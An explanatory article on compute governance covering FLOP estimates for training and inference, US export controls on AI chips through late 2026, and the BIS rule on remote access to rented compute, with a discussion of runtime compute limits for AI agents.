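# Compute governance: chip export controls, reporting thresholds, and limits on the compute that running AI agents use

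## What compute is, and the points at which it can be controlled

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. The United States already licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union attaches safety duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Most of these rules apply before an AI system is used, when someone acquires the chips or trains the model. But AI systems increasingly work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps, call software tools and often start more copies of themselves. An agent consumes computing power for as long as it runs. Whether the existing rules could also limit a running agent depends on what a regulator can measure, when it can do so, and whose help it has.

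### Stock, rate and total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that people use "compute" for both the hardware and the amount of calculation it does. It helps to distinguish three quantities. A stock is the number of chips somebody holds. A rate is how fast those chips calculate, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total is the number of operations performed over a piece of work, in FLOP. The article compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. If we extend the comparison, the rate is the car's speed and the stock is the size of the fleet.

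An AI chip is a processor that does very many multiplications and additions at once. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates the H100's speed from its parts: 528 calculating units, each doing 1,024 operations per clock tick, at 1.83 billion ticks per second, for a total of about 989 trillion operations per second (FLOP/s). That figure is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the chip does about twice as many operations per second, and Nvidia's figures double again when the company assumes that half the values are zeros the chip can skip. A speed in FLOP/s is therefore hard to interpret without the bit length, and US export rules multiply the two to get total processing performance (TPP).

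Developers of large models wire thousands of chips together into a cluster that works as one machine. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware and models, estimated that the world's stock of working chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s. Its best guess was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

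Multiplying a chip's speed by the time it runs gives the total number of operations it performs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. They also warn that laws set thresholds on both speed and total operations. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that the government revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and, separately, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster exactly at the first threshold, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the second.

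### Training, inference and two formulas

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts those numbers by running data through the model. Inference uses the trained model to compute an output from an input, such as a question. Language models handle text as tokens, fragments about as long as a short word, and produce an answer one token at a time. An agent runs inference in a loop. The software around the model feeds each output and the results of any tool calls back in as the next input, until the task ends or somebody stops it. The loop itself does not fix in advance how many tokens the task will take.

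Two approximations convert all this into FLOP:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Both formulas go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models (2020)*, and researchers still use the same factors, as in *ScAn-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark for methods of predicting model performance. *CWM (2025)*, a paper on a model that writes code, explains where the factors come from. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the weights should change. This pass takes about twice as much compute as running the model, because the computer has to calculate gradients for the inputs as well as for the weights, so it adds 4 and brings the training factor to 6. The inference formula counts only "active" weights because many current models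 send each token through only some of their weights. For those models, the training formula should use the active count too.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the training formula to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

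Now suppose a user sends that model a request that comes to 1,000 tokens, prompt and answer together:

2 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP

An H100 running at its peak rate could do this in less than a hundredth of a second. An agent that ran on the same model and processed 2 million tokens during a task would use about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A thousand such agents would use about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only one five-thousandth of the training compute. The two formulas imply that total inference compute across all users overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that, for widely used systems, inference compute eventually exceeds training compute by several orders of magnitude.

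The formulas can understate the compute that agents use because they leave out the work a model does to relate each new token to the earlier text in its context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats that work as minor when the context is shorter than about twelve times the model's internal width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For a standard model with a width of 8,000, the omitted work equals the work the formulas count when the context reaches 96,000 tokens. An agent that has been reading files and tool results for hours can pass that point, and the formulas then leave out more than half of the compute it uses.

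The total can also be calculated without knowing anything about the model. The European Commission allows developers to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. One model in its examples took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which at half the peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is almost nine times the training compute of the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, although this model had only 1 billion parameters, so size alone is a poor guide to training compute. The same method works for inference, and a company that rents out chips can do most of the calculation from its billing records.

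### Why compute looks governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the standard case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute has four properties that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few suppliers make it.

Large clusters are detectable because they need industrial buildings, cooling and a power supply that somebody has to approve. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But a satellite image of a building does not show what its chips are computing, and most large data centers also do a great deal of work other than AI.

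Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, and because two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Information is much harder to restrict. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

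Quantifiability is the most obvious of the four. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network bandwidth, whereas nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team. But an inspector can establish what a chip could do more easily than what it did. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the compute rules in force rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and that no jurisdiction he surveyed can check those figures independently by technical means.

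Supply is concentrated at several steps. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, that ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and that Nvidia designed over 90% of data-center graphics processors. Chip design has since become less concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU AI chips in the third quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

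All four properties are strongest for big clusters, so they favor rules on training, as Sastry and colleagues say. A single copy of a model runs on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it, so it is very hard to find every computer running a copy, particularly if someone has published or stolen the weights. They add that even small-scale use of a model could do great damage, for example by helping to design a pathogen, and that this could happen inside the company that built it, before release. They conclude that rules on deployment alone would not be enough.

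That is a good argument for regulating training, but it does not rule out regulating systems once they are running. The same authors note that serving a frontier model to many users takes thousands of chips in specialized data centers, and that a significant share of this capacity is in relatively few places. No compute rule worth having would reach a person running one small model at home, but a company running a hundred thousand agents on a frontier model uses hardware much closer to that of a training run.

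### Where a rule can act

Anyone using AI chips to train or run a model must own or rent them. A rule can therefore apply at four points: owning chips, renting them, training a model, and running one.

| Control point | Unit measured | Moment of measurement | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the chip | Speed of the chip, adjusted for bit length; number of chips | Before shipment | Chipmaker or exporter |
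| Rental of capacity | Number of chips, chip-hours, speed of the cluster | When the customer signs up, and as use accumulates | Compute provider |
| Training run | Total FLOP | Estimated beforehand, calculated during or after the run | Developer |
| Running system | FLOP, tokens or chip-hours per second, task or period | Continuously, while the system runs | Compute provider, or the developer if it runs its own chips |

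An export license, for example, applies at the point of sale. Its great strength is that it needs no cooperation from the eventual user, but once the chip has been delivered, its holder can use it for any computation. At the point of rental, a government can require the compute provider to establish who its customer is, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. This requirement can cover even the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI rents its capacity, as of 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A rule on rental does not cover a developer such as Google that trains and runs models on its own chips. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the training run, whether the developer owns or rents the chips.

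A rule on the running system would be based on the most information, because the agent is already acting. It would also take the most work, because somebody has to keep measuring for as long as the agent runs.

### Runtime limits and runtime gates

A runtime compute limit caps the compute that a deployed system may use per second, per task or per period. A system counts as deployed here even if only its developer's staff use it.

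The unit of a compute ceiling determines what it restricts. A ceiling per second limits how many copies can work at once and how fast, but not the total: an agent held to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what one H100 can do at its peak, could still perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A ceiling per task limits how long an agent can work on one task, but would fail if the agent could start copies with their own allowances, so the copies' use has to count against the original's allowance. A ceiling per period, such as a month, limits the total for a customer or a model but would allow the whole amount to be used in one burst.

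A runtime gate is a rule or device that releases compute to a running system only while stated conditions hold. The conditions need not concern quantity, and might instead be that a license is still valid or that a named person has approved the next hour of work. An agent could lose its compute when an approval lapsed, even if it was well below any usage ceiling, and could properly use an enormous amount while the approval stood.

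Both differ from the one-off thresholds that laws now apply to training. A developer crosses such a threshold once, and the resulting duties then apply to the model however many people use it. Crossing the threshold does not stop anything. Heim and Koessler defend training thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, with later tests determining which restrictions apply. A runtime limit, by contrast, is itself a restriction. It needs a meter that runs continuously and a way to slow or stop the system when the count reaches the ceiling. If the limit covers a day or a month, the count restarts at the end of each period.

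A single mechanism can be both a limit and a gate. Ansari describes proposed chip designs in which a small security circuit holds an allowance that shrinks with each authorized computation. The allowance is a limit. The circuit is also a gate if the chip halts when the allowance runs out and an outside authority renews it only for users who meet its terms. Ansari says this kind of on-chip metering still needs research and development and has no working prototype. A software limit on a provider's own servers needs no new chip, but whoever controls the software can change the limit.

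## Export controls on AI chips

The sale of the chip is the earliest point at which a government can control compute. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which list goods that require a license to send to certain places or people. Nvidia's H100 has been on the list since 2022. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, so an H100 can reach its buyer without entering the United States, but US law still applies to it under a series of tests.

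### From a chip to a license

Every listed item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the servers and other computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some chips already had a different ECCN, for instance because they also encrypt data, and exporters complained that their compliance systems could not handle two classifications for one product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a paragraph, marked ".z", to nine existing ECCNs for items that meet the AI chip limits.

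Whether a chip meets those limits depends mainly on its total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A chip's speed roughly doubles when the bit length halves, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different bit length. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. An H100 measures 814 square millimeters and scores about 19. This second measure catches small chips that are fast for their size, which a buyer could otherwise collect in large numbers to do the work of a few big ones. A data-center chip needs a license for restricted destinations if it meets any of these conditions:

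- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

BIS has used these figures since October 2023, and a bill now before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would write them into statute.

The United States can claim jurisdiction over a chip made in Taiwan under the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the rule covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. The rule has several versions, each for a particular combination of item, destination, user and use. The bureau added one for advanced chips in October 2022. An exporter answers a list of questions for each version, and a version does not apply if any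 answer is "no".

The license requirement also depends on a chip's destination. Since October 2023 it has covered three groups of countries. The most restricted, Country Group D:5, contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists exceptions for certain US-related buyers in the first five of these countries and for preapproved companies in the Emirates.

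License requirements depend on where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as well as on the buyer's address. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needs a license for a chip that a German company can buy freely. As Holland & Knight explain, the November 2026 rule also requires factories to get a license before handing over certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorized. Designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorized.

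If an export requires a license under these tests, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other agencies. The published review policy largely determines the outcome. Under a "presumption of denial", the agencies refuse by default, and under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. For most of the period since 2022, the policy for advanced chips going to China was a presumption of denial.

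### Why the limits kept changing

BIS has repeatedly revised its controls, often after a chipmaker designed a product that fell just outside them. The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing speed with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results, and slow links leave many of them idle. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with a TPP of 312 × 16, or about 5,000. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but links of only 400 GB/s.

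In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and began judging chips by TPP. It also added a performance density test so that companies could not avoid the controls by selling smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, so it narrowly misses the second and third conditions above. Nvidia had cut only the chip's processing speed, and the H20 can read its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, somewhat faster than the H100.

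In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. BIS justified the control by pointing to the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. The control mainly affects Chinese chipmakers, who can design a fast processor but may still lack the memory to supply it with data quickly enough.

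In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The administration reversed the ban the same year, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The AI Overwatch Act, which is before Congress, would restore the bandwidth test for any chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, link bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together.

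President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026, by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Memory bandwidth, which had been the reason for stopping the H20, now helped define which much faster chips China could have.

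### Why memory speed matters for running models

A chip running a language model has to read all the model's active weights from memory for each token it writes. In a model with 50 billion active weights stored as 8-bit numbers, those weights take up 50 gigabytes. A chip with memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s can therefore write at most 130 tokens a second for a single user, and a chip with 1,400 GB/s can write at most 28.

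The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token needs 2 × 50 billion operations, or 10¹¹ FLOP, by the inference formula given earlier. An H100 doing about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second could in principle process 20,000 tokens a second. A chip serving one user therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

Memory bandwidth rarely limits training, because the chip loads each weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens together. Reading a long prompt works the same way. When generating text, companies that serve models recover some of the lost speed by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. That makes total processing performance (TPP) matter for inference too. But the chip must also read each conversation's stored context separately, and an agent that has worked for hours has a long context. Splitting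 the model over several chips combines their memory bandwidth but increases the traffic between them, which is a good reason to limit memory bandwidth and link bandwidth together.

A limit on TPP thus mainly restricts training, while a limit on memory bandwidth mainly restricts running models. For example, the H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP and would be a poor choice for training a frontier model, yet it can generate tokens for a single user slightly faster than the H100.

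### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to control where AI chips went throughout the world. The rule required a license for advanced chips going to any country and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* (2025) describes three tiers: allies with few restrictions, a middle group with moderate ones, and a third group with severe ones. The first tier had 18 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), and the rule set country allocations for chips going elsewhere.

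Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Days earlier, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, arguing that it would stifle innovation and damage relations with the middle group. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule is the closest the United States has come to capping the total compute of whole countries, but nobody enforced it, so there is no evidence of how such a cap would work.

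### What US law allows China to buy

As of the start of December 2026, Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain off limits to China. Exporters may sell the H200 and its equivalents there under license, on conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in January. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders. Its total exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in total processing performance (TPP), may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer may not be a military user or give one remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first, where a 25% tariff applies.

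The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data center in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

Beijing has done as much as Washington to limit these sales. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 it announced that it had stopped shipping these chips but gave no reason.

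Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4, 2026, that Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act would bar companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A House version, which Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) described in January, would require notice to Congress before BIS approves covered exports, as with major arms sales. The bill's definition of a covered chip includes chips much less powerful than Blackwell, such as the H200, which qualifies on TPP, and the H20, which qualifies on memory bandwidth alone.

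House and Senate leaders have agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. When Eastland wrote, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, had just given it, but the defense bill had not passed and its final text was not yet public. In 2025 a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate but was left out of that year's defense bill after the White House opposed it. The AI Overwatch Act has now passed that stage of negotiation, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

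### What the controls have achieved

Nvidia's sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, but its sales elsewhere grew much faster. As a result, China's share of the company's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The falling share alone is therefore not clear evidence that the controls work. The controls limited China to weaker chips and a smaller share of Nvidia's growing sales.

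Some chips also reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how uncertain the number is. Court cases reveal only part of the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which would be about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

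The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes newer evidence from leading Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Research found numerical patterns in these weights that suggest the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which no one may export to China. This supports earlier claims by US officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but it does not establish smuggling, because a developer could have rented the chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the controls tightened, partly to serve Chinese customers remotely. Companies generally believed this remote access was legal until November 2026, when BIS restricted it.

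By most accounts China still has much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China, although it covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than those shares might suggest. Epoch AI later calculated that they had trailed it by an average of seven months since 2023. Good engineering and published research can make up for some missing chips when a developer trains a model, but they help less when millions of people want to use it, because each additional user needs more capacity. When BIS restricted remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

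Critics argue that the controls strengthen China's chip industry, which they are supposed to hold back. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to regulate American satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia and AMD have made a similar argument to the Trump administration, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that the controls might create openings for Chinese suppliers.

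The satellite comparison is a strong argument, but it assumes that China would have kept buying American chips if Washington had let it. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that Chinese leaders had pursued an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. The H200s in Hong Kong are even better evidence against that assumption, because Washington offered Chinese companies a much faster chip than the H20 and Beijing, to protect domestic suppliers, kept most of them from taking delivery. Repealing the controls would not automatically win back those customers.

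Even if each of the 572,000 accelerators Huawei produced in half a year had matched an H100, together they would have had less than a third of the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped for Google in a single quarter. Huawei's supply has not been entirely domestic. BIS said in guidance, summarized in Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), that Huawei's Ascend chips had likely been developed or produced in violation of US export controls.

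The critics add that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research. Nvidia shows little sign of this. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of that.

The controls have probably given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Huawei's chips, but Beijing's own policy also encourages this, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. There is better evidence about how the controls affect the number of chips China has. It has fewer advanced chips than it would buy or rent in an open market, and its own factories have not yet made up the difference.

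### Agents in bulk

A limit on chip sales also limits how many AI agents a country can run. Suppose Beijing let in all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. Each has about the same peak speed as an H100, so their combined peak would be about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. With the 50-billion-weight model from the earlier example, that would be enough for 6 billion tokens a second, or 120 million agents each processing 50 tokens a second. Waiting for memory would greatly reduce that number, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but the chips would still run millions of agents. Keeping the chips out denies the country that capacity for harmless uses, such as answering customer complaints, as well as harmful ones, such as breaking into computer networks.

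Export controls on chips limit where agents can run, but an agent on a server in Virginia can still work for a client in Shanghai. Small agents can also run on hardware that the controls do not cover. The House version of the AI Overwatch Act, now before Congress, would exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

Export rules do almost nothing to control what a particular agent does once a data center has its chips. The January 2026 rule comes closest. It requires a license applicant to describe how the buyer will screen its customers, list the intended remote users from eight countries and territories, and state that the facility will limit rentals for both training and inference to prevent unauthorized access. These conditions determine who may use the chips, but they do not limit how many agents an authorized user runs or for how long.

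## Licenses for renting compute remotely

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. Chinese companies could pay a data center in Malaysia or Texas to run their work on Nvidia chips that they could not legally import. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, described this practice in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion. He said ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

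The US government moved against this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, November 19, 2026, while BIS was still collecting comments. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI because an executive order changed the official term. Its main addition to the export regulations is section 744.24, an end-use control, which applies because of what somebody will do with the chips and not only because of what they are or where they go.

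### The 12-million trigger

Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from listed countries. The list consists of Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. As with chip sales, a company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

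Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips added together. National Law Review puts one H100 at 15,832, which gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

It takes 95 eight-chip servers to hold 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 provides the same computing power with 334 chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer have more than twice that much computing power every year without a license. In May 2025, BIS guidance directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s draw only about 1 megawatt before cooling.

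A customer with that many chips has far less compute than frontier training uses. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's training threshold, and more than eight years to perform 10²⁶. But BIS wants to stop companies from listed countries from running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips are much more useful for running a model than for training one. The trigger is set in TPP, which measures speed, so a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s stays below it no matter how long it uses them.

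A data center cannot avoid the trigger by dividing one customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS counts access across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. The rule does not settle whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate restricted companies, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s, each has about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the trigger, but together they have 15.8 million, and a cautious operator will use the combined figure.

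The control also covers some customers that are not Chinese themselves. In the preamble, which explains the rule before the legal text, BIS extends the license requirement to a data center whose customer trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. For example, a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners might rent 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a company in Shanghai. Anyone who supplied the chips knowing of this arrangement would need a license.

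The one exception is that a supplier needs no license if the data center gives the listed-country companies computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as an online shop or a video feed does. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and that the supplier must submit information to BIS to use the exception. The same chips can both rank videos and generate them, so the exception works only if someone knows what the customer is computing, which a report filed in advance does not show.

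### What suppliers must find out

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by choosing not to find out for sure. Section 744.24 also requires suppliers to obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies from listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. This is broader than the test for whether a license is needed, which depends on where a company is headquartered. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the license requirement by spinning off a subsidiary or reorganizing.

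If a data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a server maker could sell to an operator that kept no records and truthfully say it knew nothing about the operator's customers.

The two-step inquiry will be awkward because a chipmaker may not sell directly to the data center, and the data center may not deal directly with the company that uses the computing power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to rewrite contracts to require customers to disclose who their own customers are. The rule has no exception for foreign data centers that US companies operate. BIS can also skip the inquiry and notify a company that a particular shipment needs a license.

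### Why a new customer counts as a transfer

US export controls cover goods that leave the United States, goods that go from one foreign country to another, and "transfers" within a foreign country. A transfer can be a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, even if the item doesn't move.

Suppose a data center in Japan lawfully imported 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rented them to local banks. In 2027 one bank leaves, and the operator offers the 1,000 chips that bank used to a company in Shenzhen. Those chips amount to 15.8 million TPP, and BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer, even though the chips stay in their racks under the same operator. The operator therefore needs a license before it serves the new customer, and would need one even if another company had imported the chips.

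Unlike an ordinary export license, which concerns a single shipment, Section 744.24 creates a duty that stays with the chips for as long as someone uses them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a license must tell the recipient about this duty. The operator must then track how much capacity it provides to companies from listed countries, because any new contract could take the total over the trigger.

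This makes section 744.24 a control on continuing use. It resembles a runtime gate in that, above 12 million TPP, the operator may keep supplying compute only while it has permission. But the permission concerns the customer and, like the January conditions on H200 sales, does not limit the customer's agents. An operator without a license also has to cut off the compute itself, because no device does so.

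Services that existed before the rule are harder to fit into this scheme, since a data center that has served the same Chinese company since 2024 has not changed anything. BIS gave such data centers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue, and just applying by then is not enough. The provision applies to centers that supply a "significant volume" of compute. The rule does not define that phrase, but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12 million TPP.

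An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. The threat seems to concern the chips an operator buys next more than the ones it already has. That is serious for a cloud company that must buy each new generation to stay competitive, but less so for an operator willing to run its old H100s until they wear out.

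BIS also relies on an older control, section 744.23, which since 2023 has required a license for chips exported "for an entity" from a listed country. BIS now interprets that phrase to include a company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's total compute. This interpretation can cover data centers that are too small for the new trigger. A center with 400 H100s has only about 6.3 million TPP, but if its owner bought the chips to serve a single Chinese company, the supplier could still have needed a license.

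### The dispute over legal authority

The law behind these rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but renting out a computer is a service. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the official position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity does not ship anything to the user, so the export regulations did not cover the service. Cloud companies based their compliance on that advice for nearly twenty years.

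BIS seems to have doubted that it could change its position without Congress. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities it can license and punish. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators from both parties sponsored their own version, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Opponents of the rule can fairly ask why BIS sought a power it now claims it already had.

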